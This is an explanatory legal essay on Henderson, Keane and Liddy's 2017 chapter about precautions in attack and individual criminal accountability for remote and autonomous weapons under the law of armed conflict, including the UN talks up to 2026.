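# Henderson, Keane and Liddy on precautions in attack and individual accountability for remote and autonomous weapons

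## What does the chapter argue, and what law does it apply?

*Remote and Autonomous Warfare Systems: Precautions in Attack and Individual Accountability* is a book chapter on the law of armed conflict, the rules that govern conduct in war (also called international humanitarian law). Ian Henderson, Patrick Keane and Josh Liddy, all Australians, published it in 2017 in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*, edited by the law professor Jens David Ohlin. The chapter deals with weapons that take the attacker away from the place of attack. These include drones flown by crews on another continent and weapons that find and strike targets by themselves once somebody has activated them. The authors ask what an attacker must do to protect civilians when using such weapons, and how the law can hold people to account for the results.

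Henderson, Keane and Liddy (2017) note that armies have always wanted to hit the enemy from far away and keep their own people out of the enemy's reach. They see remotely operated vehicles, which let armies do both, as the latest step in this history and autonomous weapons as the next. They then apply Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks in international armed conflict, and consider how those who create or use the weapons may be held accountable for what happens. They conclude that neither remote nor autonomous weapons are "currently proscribed by the law of armed conflict", although an attacker can use either kind unlawfully. This summary is based on the chapter's published abstract.

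The history supports that conclusion better for remote weapons than for autonomous ones. A drone crew is in much the same legal position as a bomber crew, because in both cases people study a target with whatever instruments they have and decide whether to attack it. Distance changes what they can see and how long they can watch, but they still make the decision. With autonomous weapons, as the chapter describes them, machines make decisions to attack human beings. Precedents about longer-ranged weapons cannot settle whether the law allows that, so this part of the thesis depends on the legal analysis alone.

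Ohlin arranged the Handbook around the same idea of a continuum. The chapter (pages 335–370) opens Part III, "Remoteness through autonomous weapons". In another chapter, *The characterization of remote warfare under international humanitarian law*, Cullen (2017) treats remotely piloted vehicles, cyber operations and autonomous weapons as separate modes of remote attack.

### The authors

Henderson had worked as a targeting lawyer. According to Just Security's undated biography, *Ian Scott Henderson*, he joined the Royal Australian Air Force in 1990 while a law student, and in 2003 he was the senior Australian legal officer in the Combined Air Operations Centre in the Middle East. He also spent two years on loan to United States Central Command as an adviser on the law of armed conflict, worked as a senior military prosecutor, and ran legal training for Australian military lawyers and commanders.

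Henderson's earlier book, *The Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2009), covers both subjects of the 2017 chapter, precautions and individual accountability. It analyses what counts as a lawful target and how much harm to civilians an attacker may accept, then describes a process for assessing legal responsibility for targeting decisions "in a complex decision-making environment". In an air operations centre, many people contribute to an attack, and a lawyer who has studied such decisions will probably see an autonomous weapon as one more element in a chain of human decisions rather than as a robot replacing a lone soldier. Henderson has since had to decide on real prosecutions as Australia's Director of Military Prosecutions, a post he took up on 1 July 2021 for a five-year term (Office of the Director of Military Prosecutions, 2025).

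Liddy, also an air force legal officer, was on exchange in the operations and international law directorate of US Air Force headquarters from 2015 to 2018, and the chapter appeared during that time. His biography accompanies CAAF's *Comparison of Four Allied Military Justice Systems*, a panel outline on the website of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. ANU Law School's *Joshua Liddy* lists his doctoral topic as liability for negligent killing and injury in armed conflict. This is close to the hardest question about autonomous weapons, because an accident with one may involve carelessness but no intent. Keane is very probably the Air Commodore Patrick Keane whom Aldred's *RAAF sets a legal record* names as Director General of the Australian forces' Military Legal Service.

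### Remote weapons and autonomous weapons

A remote weapon system is one that a person controls from far away. A familiar example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that carries missiles and bombs. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it over a satellite link, often from a base in the United States, and a person chooses the target and releases the weapon.

The most widely used definition of autonomous weapon systems comes from the US Department of Defense. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. One autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, which operators launch towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it detects a radar signal, then dives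 into the radar without anyone having approved that particular target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, makes the same distinction. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* explains that the ICRC's definition excludes present-day drones because a human operator does the targeting and firing. In practice there are degrees of autonomy, and the Australian Army's framework, which the research organisation RAND described to a parliamentary inquiry, has four levels. At the lowest, a human operates the machine remotely. Next come "automatic" systems with a human in the loop, then "autonomic" ones, which a human supervises or tasks, and finally autonomous systems, which act independently after a human has started them. The Parliament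 of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* also reports RAND's warning that the American, Chinese and British definitions each differ "to some legally significant degree".

Henderson, Keane and Liddy write of the "potential development" of autonomous weapons, and of calls to ban them before the technology can be developed. On the American definition, however, such weapons already existed in 2017. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* lists the Harpy with a South Korean sentry gun and a Russian ground vehicle, but calls "autonomous weapons" a somewhat problematic catch-all for such different machines. Navies had also long used close-in weapon systems, rapid-firing guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list*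 (Massingham, 2021) describes these as highly predictable devices for uncluttered surroundings.

Henderson, Keane and Liddy seem to have in mind something more demanding, a weapon that decides to attack people. The claim that autonomous weapons are not banned is easy to accept for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but much harder to accept for a machine that hunts fighters in a town, even though both may fall into the same legal category.

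### The rules on attacks

Four parts of the law matter most in this debate. Distinction is the duty to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Distinction also outlaws any weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. An attacker must not go ahead if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (treaty text, quoted in Breeze, 2023, *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*). The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a violation. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military gain.

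Precautions in attack are the practical steps that make the other two principles effective. Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including both military and humanitarian considerations.

Weapons reviews come much earlier, before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not require the state to publish its conclusion. Henderson had already written about these reviews with the engineer Alan Backstrom. Anderson, in *Readings*, took their main point to be that lawyers and engineers should work together throughout a weapon's design to examine it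 as a whole system.

Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, including Russia, China, Britain, France and Australia. The United States, Pakistan and Iran signed it but never ratified it. India, Turkey and Israel, which makes the Harpy, have not joined. The treaty therefore does not bind several of the states with the most experience of armed drones. But customary international law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, still binds them. Distinction and proportionality are customary beyond serious dispute, and Breeze describes the duty to verify targets as customary too. The customary status of weapons reviews is more doubtful. The United States carries them out, but as a matter of its own policy.

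### What "not banned" means

Lawyers distinguish the means of warfare (weapons) from the methods (how people use them). A rifle is a lawful means, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if a treaty or custom prohibits it by name, as with chemical weapons, or if it falls under a general prohibition, for instance because nobody can aim it or because it causes needless suffering. In 2017 no treaty named autonomous weapons. Autonomy describes how a weapon finds its target, not what the warhead does to the person it hits, so the rule against needless suffering has little bearing on it.

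The general prohibition on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature could still rule out a particular design. It would cover a machine that could not tell a soldier from a farmer in any setting where its makers meant it to operate, and a proper weapons review should stop such a machine. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who take a similar position to the chapter's in *Out of the loop*, accept that the law might prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons outright. This is compatible with the chapter's thesis that the law does not ban the whole class, since the thesis does not imply that every autonomous weapon is lawful.

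The claim is also about the law in force at the time. Schmitt and Thurnher go considerably further, calling an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". Henderson and his co-authors make no such recommendation in their abstract. They expect continued advocacy about what the law ought to be, and add that the new systems may change the role of combatants but will probably not reduce the role of lawyers. Someone could accept their whole reading of the law and still campaign for a new treaty, since anyone who thinks one is necessary has reason to agree that the existing treaties contain no ban.

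### The calls for a ban

By 2017 the campaign for such a treaty was about five years old. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on what they called fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. They argued that the weapons would be unable to distinguish civilians from fighters or to judge proportionality, and would lack the compassion that sometimes keeps a soldier from firing. They also warned of what later writers call an accountability gap, in which an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully and no person is criminally responsible. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in April 2013. Soon after, Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to adopt national moratoria on the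 weapons. Governments held informal meetings of experts in Geneva each year from 2014 to 2016, and formal discussions began there in November 2017, when a Group of Governmental Experts first met.

Campaigners for a ban had a precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before any army had used such lasers in war. Acting early is attractive because governments seldom give up a weapon their forces have come to depend on. But a prediction about what software will never be able to do is a poor basis for a permanent rule. If later machines could distinguish civilians from combatants better than frightened soldiers do, the ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Schmitt and Thurnher also thought that advocates of a ban underestimated how far existing law would control the weapons.

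The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that existing law already presupposes human judgement behind a decision to kill, and that states may not hand this judgement to an automated process, however well it performs. His article appeared in *New technologies and warfare* (2012), the same issue of the ICRC's journal as Backstrom and Henderson's. Of the early arguments, his conflicts most directly with the 2017 chapter, because he finds in the law the prohibition that Henderson, Keane and Liddy say is missing. On custom, at least, their argument is stronger than his. A customary rule needs broad agreement among states, and the governments in Geneva disagreed about whether the law requires a human to select each target. *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020), by the campaign group SafeGround, reported that the Australian government thought a ban premature but acknowledged considerable risks in the technology.

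## How do the duties of precaution apply when a machine selects the target?

The treaty expressly assigns three of the seven relevant duties in Article 57 to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not specify who must carry out the other four. This caused little trouble as long as a person always chose the target and aimed the weapon at it.

| Duty | Who must act | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
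| Take constant care to spare civilians | Not specified; in practice everyone involved | Throughout military operations |
| Verify that the target is military | Those who plan or decide | Before the attack |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Those who plan or decide | During planning |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | Those who plan or decide | At the decision to launch |
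| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Not specified; in practice anyone able to stop it | For as long as anyone can stop it |
| Give effective advance warning | Not specified; in practice commanders | Before attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit |
| Choose the least dangerous of several similar targets | Not specified; in practice whoever chooses | Whenever there is a choice |

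The abstract of the 2017 chapter gives the authors' conclusion about the law but not their reading of each duty. The best indication of that reading is an earlier article, Backstrom and Henderson's *New capabilities in warfare* (2012). It cites conversations between Henderson and Keane in 2011 and 2012, so two of the chapter's three authors were evidently discussing these problems by then. Jensen went through most of Article 57 clause by clause in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) and, like them, found no bar to autonomous weapons as such.

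### Constant care and verification

Constant care applies to more than attacks. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol extends it to any movement or manoeuvre "with a view to combat", so it covers a driverless supply truck as well as a weapon. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, reads "constant" as requiring people to know what is happening throughout an operation, not only while preparing it. A weapon that nobody watches after launch is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Its users would have to restrict its flight so tightly that nothing they need to know about is likely to happen during it.

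The duty to verify targets changes more. A drone crew verifies the vehicle or building in front of its camera, but people who launch an anti-radar weapon such as the Harpy can verify only that a certain type of signal is military and that the area probably contains no civilian source of it. If Article 57 requires somebody to verify the particular object, nobody has done so. If planners may instead verify a class of objects in a defined place and period, they can meet the duty before launch, provided they have good grounds to believe that whatever the weapon finds there will be military. The more permissive reading is probably correct, since navies and air forces have used homing torpedoes and anti-radar missiles for decades without other states treating every such attack as unlawful. Under that reading, compliance depends heavily on what the planners know about the area.

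Jensen supports a broad reading of "plan or decide" with a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot attacks in bad weather without seeing the target, relying on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. The scenario shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who verifies the target. But a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already examined that specific target, so the scenario does not show that verification can be skipped.

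The negotiating record is of little help because delegates in the 1970s were not thinking about weapons that pick targets. Their dispute over the phrase was about rank. Switzerland complained that it might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and several other delegations shared the worry. But most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide alone.

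In Backstrom and Henderson's account, commanders and engineers do part of the verification in advance, when they decide what the weapon may attack. One munition the pair discuss could detect a T-72 tank, pass over it as a low priority and keep searching for a mobile missile launcher. Backstrom and Henderson presume that high-priority targets will be plainly military and so easier for software to recognise, although an ambulance the enemy misused as a command vehicle would still be difficult. A system can also alert another sensor or a human operator instead of firing. Target authorisation then consists of two lists, one of targets the weapon may attack on its own and one of targets it may only report.

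### Choosing the weapon and weighing the harm

The duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm can favour an autonomous weapon. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the command centre, or send in a small autonomous drone. The drone recognises uniforms well but can mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so it will probably kill three to five civilians. Wood assumes for illustration that proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths, so both weapons would pass that test. But the attacker must also minimise civilian harm, and therefore has to use the drone unless there is a good military reason to save it for another mission.

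This is somewhat uncomfortable, since the bomb kills the cleaners because they are near a target, whereas the drone shoots at them. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre, and that a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. This reply works because the building is a military objective. It works much less well for a weapon that searches a town, because a town is not a military objective, and if the weapon picks out a school bus, it has not hit anything near what the attacker was aiming at. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on area and time could be a grave danger, and that the test is whether it is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

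Proportionality raises a similar problem. A drone crew compares the expected civilian harm with the value of a known target, but planners who leave the selection to the weapon do not know what it will find or who will be nearby. One way to comply is to launch only if a strike on the least valuable permitted target, at the worst likely moment, would still be proportionate. Averaging over all possible strikes instead is dangerous, because a valuable strike in the desert could make up for a nearly worthless one beside a hospital. Planners who prefer to average do have some support from Australia's declaration on the Protocol, cited by Backstrom and Henderson, which measures military advantage by "the attack considered as a whole".

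### Stopping, warning and choosing between targets

Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an attack when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but it does not say to whom this must be apparent. On a literal reading, an attacker could escape the duty by not watching. The rest of the article makes that reading hard to accept. An attacker who could feasibly have used a weapon with a link to an operator, but chose one without, has probably failed in the duty on choice of means, and it is hard to see how that attacker took constant care.

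Jensen points out that nobody can recall a shell or certain missiles either, and quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's remark that this has been so since the catapult. But a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas the newer Harpy can stay in the air for up to nine hours, long enough for a market to open, fill with people and close. Jensen concedes that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack on evidence from outside or from their own sensors, a requirement nobody applies to howitzers.

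Fire Shadow, a British loitering munition that Backstrom and Henderson describe, had such a link, so its operator could divert it or return it to circling if an attack threatened excessive harm. But jamming can cut a link, and anti-radar weapons fly where jamming is likely, so planners also have to decide beforehand what the weapon will do if it loses contact. A link is also of little use if one operator has to oversee too many weapons at once.

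Jensen does not discuss warnings. Planners can tell a district that attacks on radars are coming, but they cannot name the site or the hour. With an anti-radar weapon, even a general warning might help the attacker, because enemy crews who switch off their radars cannot use them against aircraft. If success depends on surprise, circumstances may not permit any warning. Wood mentions reports that some South Korean sentry guns can call out warnings by themselves, but a warning called out just before firing gives little advance notice.

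The last duty is to choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A weapon that dives at the first radar it detects does not compare targets, even though two radars a kilometre apart may have very different numbers of people living beside them. Planners can compare the sites in advance and set a search area that excludes the one where an attack would endanger more civilians. Designers could also make the weapon consider danger to civilians when it ranks targets, if it had data on who lives nearby. Jensen thinks this choice inherently requires judgement, but that autonomous weapons may prove good at it because they can circle and collect information for longer.

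### An invented example

Suppose that a loitering anti-radar weapon searches an area with 20 civilian emitters, such as weather and harbour radars. (All the figures here are invented.) The weapon has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each of them for a target. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 18%:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If the planners shrink the area until it holds only 5 civilian emitters, the chance falls to about 5%:

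1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

Other precautions also lower the risk. The weapon encounters fewer emitters if its flight is shorter or takes place when the harbour radars are off. Planners can program it to ignore known civilian radars by position and frequency. They can also require a second sensor or a human operator to confirm each target. If that check caught nine mistakes in ten, the risk with all 20 emitters would be about 2%, a greater improvement than shrinking the area.

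The 1% figure has to come from testing. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than 1%, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 report for the US Department of Defense which found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable with real data. The software is far better now, but an enemy still has a strong incentive to create conditions that differ from those in the laboratory.

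The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A weapon with an average error rate of 1% may misidentify one model of weather radar every time, and the most important precaution is then to find out whether the area contains that model.

The law sets no percentage above which such an attack becomes unlawful, and it is hard to see how it could. The 18% figure does not distinguish between hitting an unattended weather mast and hitting an airport radar with staff beside it. What is feasible also depends on the circumstances. An attacker who could have cut the risk from 5% to 1% by waiting until morning may be in breach at 5%, while 18% might be lawful if the emitters are unattended and the enemy radar is guiding missiles. The attacker also cannot simply weigh the risk against the military advantage, because proportionality normally concerns incidental harm from a strike on a real target. Attacking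 a weather radar by mistake is a failure of verification, and the attacker must first have done everything feasible to prevent it.

Courts have expressed the required level of certainty in words rather than numbers. In the Galić case (2003), which Backstrom and Henderson cite, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that attackers must not strike a normally civilian object when it is "not reasonable to believe" that the enemy is using the object for military action.

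The risk of a mistake grows over repeated flights, and a planner responsible for only one of them may not notice. After fourteen flights, each over five civilian emitters, the chance of at least one mistake is about 50%. The planning duties apply to each attack separately, so nobody may have had to approve that combined risk.

### Does a human have to make the assessment?

Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes "a particular analysis that must be completed" but does not require a human to complete it. If a machine could apply the rules better than people do, requiring people to apply them would lead to more civilian deaths. Jensen therefore argues that the standard should be the best possible application of the law, rather than the best that humans can manage. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, took the same position in 2019, saying that human control can be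 a useful means of complying with the law but is not "an end in itself". Germany and Greece held that the law requires a degree of human control, and Jensen infers from the disagreement that states have not accepted such a rule.

The ICRC says the rules require "context-specific judgements" from the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that weapons must leave them able to make these judgements. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist quoted by Jensen, explains why a machine might struggle. Terms such as "excessive" may be vague on purpose, so that commanders can respond to circumstances and others can challenge their decisions later. A system that learns from examples needs somebody to label them right or wrong, and such labels hardly exist for proportionality. Backstrom and Henderson call this area of law "part art and not just pure science". But they evidently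 thought autonomous systems could comply with proportionality, because they cite as a "contrary view" the lawyer Markus Wagner's conclusion that such systems will never be able to.

The wording favours the ICRC in one respect. Somebody has to be satisfied that the attack complies, because those who plan or decide are people and a machine cannot owe a legal duty. This does not mean that the person must approve every target, and approval may not achieve much anyway. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped to develop the idea of "meaningful human control", say that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

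Wood reaches much the same result as Jensen by nearly opposite reasoning. Wood argues that an autonomous weapon never decides or attacks. It carries out a process for the people who launched it, and they must understand it well enough to judge the risks. In practice, Jensen would let a sufficiently good machine weigh civilian lives against military advantage during the flight, whereas Wood would require the commander to do this before launch and would forbid launching a weapon whose effects are too hard to estimate. Wood's account fits the treaty better. It is also more restrictive than it sounds, because a commander can assess less in advance when the flight is longer or the area more varied.

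### The UN talks

In 2020 Jensen drew his inference from disagreement among states, and governments have since tried to settle the matter. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In 2023 its parties told the expert group in Geneva to draw up elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Drafts from the Dutch chair called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

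Three days before the group's last session opened, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain. The ICRC has asked states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, to limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale, and to ensure that a human can intervene. Article 57 may already require most of these limits as precautions in a particular attack, but a treaty would make them compulsory in every attack.

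On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari finds this description very broad in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Because it depends on capability, a sensor might count as part of such a weapon, and need a weapons review, merely because it could supply the weapon with data. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report understated the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

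Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed those negotiations at the convention's review conference in November, where any one of the 128 parties could block a decision. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a campaigner's account of the last night. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30 a.m.

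As of December 2026, "not banned" is still correct as a statement of treaty law, since no treaty in force prohibits autonomous weapons as a class or expressly requires a human to approve each target. According to Løvold, one abandoned draft would have had the instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". If states eventually agree to require human control and call this codification, they will be saying that the law had always required it, which would count against what Henderson, Keane and Liddy wrote in 2017. If states adopt the requirement as a new rule, the chapter could still have been right when it was written.

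## When can a commander, operator or developer be held responsible?

A planner who never checks whether a search area contains a hospital has broken the law of armed conflict, specifically Article 57, but has not necessarily committed a war crime. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that no war-crimes provision makes failing to take precautions a crime in itself. A court may treat the failure as evidence that the planner meant to hit civilians, but it still has to find the intention the crime requires.

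### What a prosecutor must prove

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. The prosecutor has to show that the accused directed an attack, that its target was civilians not taking a direct part in the fighting, and that the accused intended them to be the target. The attack must also have taken place in the context of an armed conflict and been associated with it, and the accused must have known the facts that made it an armed conflict. Other charges are possible, and Article 85 of Additional Protocol I contains an older version of the crime.

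| Crime | What must happen | What the accused must intend or know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking civilians (Rome Statute) | An attack with civilians as its object; nobody has to die | Intends civilians to be the object and knows that they are civilians |
| Wilful killing or murder (Rome Statute) | The death of a protected person | Means to kill, or knows that death will follow in the ordinary course of events; also knows the facts that protect the victim |
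| Disproportionate attack (Rome Statute, international conflicts only) | The launch of an attack that will do clearly excessive civilian harm | Knows that the harm will be clearly excessive |
| Attacking civilians (Article 85) | An attack with civilians as its object that causes death or serious injury | Acts "wilfully", which on the usual reading includes recklessness |

Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge". People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". When the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro, the judges read that last phrase as requiring "virtual certainty", meaning that the accused must have found it nearly impossible to imagine the consequence not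 happening. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the judgment as a refusal to extend liability to people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk, which lawyers call dolus eventualis.

This is a very high standard for weapons whose mistakes are a matter of probability. In the invented example of the anti-radar weapon, the planners faced an 18% chance of hitting at least one civilian emitter. Suppose people work beside every civilian emitter. Planners who launch anyway know of a serious risk, but they are far from virtually certain that anyone will die. Article 30 would therefore probably protect them, even if they could easily have reduced the risk.

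Responsibility is harder to judge over a long campaign. Across sixty flights that each pass five civilian emitters, the chance of at least one mistake reaches about 95%, so a commander who orders all sixty is close to certain that the weapon will hit some civilian site. But if a court treats each flight as a separate attack, nobody was virtually certain that any particular attack would hit one.

Some lawyers think the crime of attacking civilians may be an exception to Article 30, which applies "unless otherwise provided". The definition of that crime includes the word "intentionally", which might cover an attacker who accepts a likely harm. Bo and colleagues treat the question as open, but McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, takes the Katanga judgment to have confirmed that accepting a risk is not enough. One trial chamber's judgment does not bind another,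 but a prosecutor who needed the wider reading of "intentionally" would start at a disadvantage.

### Grave breaches and national law

Article 85 lists grave breaches, violations so serious that every party to Additional Protocol I must either prosecute the suspects or hand them over to a state that will. The ICRC's commentary takes "wilfully" to cover recklessness, the attitude of a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The Yugoslavia tribunal agreed, though the point is still in dispute. Ordinary negligence is not enough on either view. If the risk was unjustifiable and somebody was killed or seriously hurt, the planners with the 18% risk might therefore be guilty under Article 85 but not under the Rome Statute.

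Bo and colleagues think the requirement of death or injury could be hard to meet, because it may be difficult to find out how an autonomous weapon reached its decision and so to link the attack to its results. This difficulty is probably smaller than they suggest. If a missile hits a bus, investigators can show that the launch killed the passengers without knowing why the software chose the bus. They need to know why to decide what the people who launched it could have foreseen, which concerns the mental element.

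National courts would probably hear most such cases, since the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members of the ICC. Some states punish certain war crimes even when the accused was only negligent, and in the United States ordinary military law on homicide could cover some careless killings. Soldiers normally have immunity from ordinary criminal law for acts of war, but only if those acts comply with the law of armed conflict. A breach of Article 57 could therefore expose the attacker to a charge such as manslaughter. Even without a criminal charge, armed forces can use disciplinary measures.

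### Operators and supervisors

McDougall, who represented Australia in negotiations on amending the Rome Statute, cites the 2017 chapter when discussing several situations in which someone is at fault.

Suppose an operator deliberately gives a weapon unlawful targeting parameters, for instance by telling it to attack every adult man in a district, and knows that it will use lethal force accordingly. McDougall concludes that a prosecutor could probably prove both attacking civilians and wilful killing or murder, and cites page 359 of the chapter for a similar conclusion. The operator need not have picked out a particular victim, just as someone who leaves a bomb in a market need not have. The weapon's digital logs may make the case easier to prove. If the operator tried to hide the intention behind parameters that look neutral, such as "persons carrying long objects" in a district full of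 farmers, the prosecutor would need other evidence of what the operator knew about the district.

In the next case, an honest programming error makes the weapon engage targets indiscriminately, and somebody keeps using it after the error becomes apparent. The person at fault is whoever decided to continue, not the programmer. McDougall thinks this person would probably have the mental element for both crimes, and cites page 361 of the chapter as reaching a similar view.

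That is convincing if the fault is gross. The judges in Katanga accepted that an indiscriminate attack may count as an intentional attack on civilians, especially if the damage is very great, and that using a weapon with indiscriminate effects may help to prove it, but they stressed that the inference is not automatic. If the fault leads to a mistake on one flight in a hundred, the commander knows only of a risk, and Article 85 fits the case much better than the Rome Statute does. The commander also has to know about the fault, so a report that stays with the manufacturer or the maintenance crew does not establish a guilty mind.

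McDougall adds a related case, in which a commander knows that a weapon cannot reliably identify who is taking part in the fighting and sends it into a crowded area anyway. McDougall sees a good chance of a conviction for wilful killing or murder, because the commander knew the facts that gave the victims their protection. But a commander can know that many civilians live in an area without being virtually certain that the weapon will kill one. Documents from a weapons review could help the prosecution. Bo and colleagues suggest that using a weapon outside the conditions in its manual can be evidence of intent or knowledge. A manual that warned against use in towns would prove that its readers knew of the danger, though knowing of a danger is closer to recklessness than to intent.

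A supervisor who has a veto but cannot use it effectively is the least likely to be liable. The weapon may identify, assess and engage a target faster than a person can react, or the supervisor may have only the information the weapon provides. McDougall, citing page 362 of the chapter on this problem, says that a supervisor who contributes neither a decision nor any knowledge to the choice of target lacks the mental element. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, likewise warns that the mental element may become impossible to prove once a machine's speed rules out effective supervision. Not holding the supervisor liable is fair, since the alternative is to punish a person for failing to do something impossible. Investigators would do better to look at the commander who counted the veto as a safeguard. If the commander knew that the veto could not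 work, the breach of Article 57 is plain, but a conviction would again depend on what the commander knew about the danger to civilians.

A supervisor who has plenty of time, sees on the screen that the weapon is about to hit a school bus, and does nothing is clearly at fault morally. The law is unsettled, however, because the supervisor failed to stop an attack rather than launching one. States negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so, and some national laws implement this. A prosecutor might therefore prefer a national court, or argue that a supervisor who can stop the attack is one of the people directing it.

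Most real cases would involve more people. Henderson and colleagues evidently expect armed forces to keep their usual chain of authorisation, since they write that letting a weapon override it would be "contrary to current practice in modern armed forces" (quoted by Bo and colleagues). A human will therefore have approved the weapon's use. This helps investigators find the people involved, but it does not show that any of them had a guilty mind. A tester may know the weapon's error rate, an intelligence officer may know how many civilians live in the area, and the operator may know neither. Each is entitled to assume that the others have done their work in good faith, so it is possible that nobody knew enough to be guilty.

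### Developers

A programmer who deliberately writes software to target civilians is in much the same position as an operator who enters unlawful parameters. If the soldiers who deploy the weapon don't know about the programmer's plan, the programmer commits the crime through them, a form of liability known as indirect perpetration. If they are part of the plan, they and the programmer are co-perpetrators. In practice, it is hard to identify the individual responsible, because many teams write the software for a complex weapon, sometimes without knowing of one another.

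Developers may also be accessories to someone else's crime. According to McDougall, the Australian lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack concluded in 2014 that a court was unlikely to convict them on this basis under existing law. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, but developers usually finish their work before the conflict begins. The law had also not clearly recognised that a person can aid a crime before the main offender commits it. Finally, the Rome Statute requires an accessory of this kind to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so knowing that the work will help is not enough.

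The point about timing looks the weakest. The Statute includes "providing the means" for a crime, and people normally provide the means beforehand. The required connection with a conflict is a real obstacle for a weapon designed in peacetime, but Bo and colleagues note that developers may program or upgrade the software during a war. An engineer who sends new targeting software to an army in the field would struggle to argue that the work was unrelated to the fighting.

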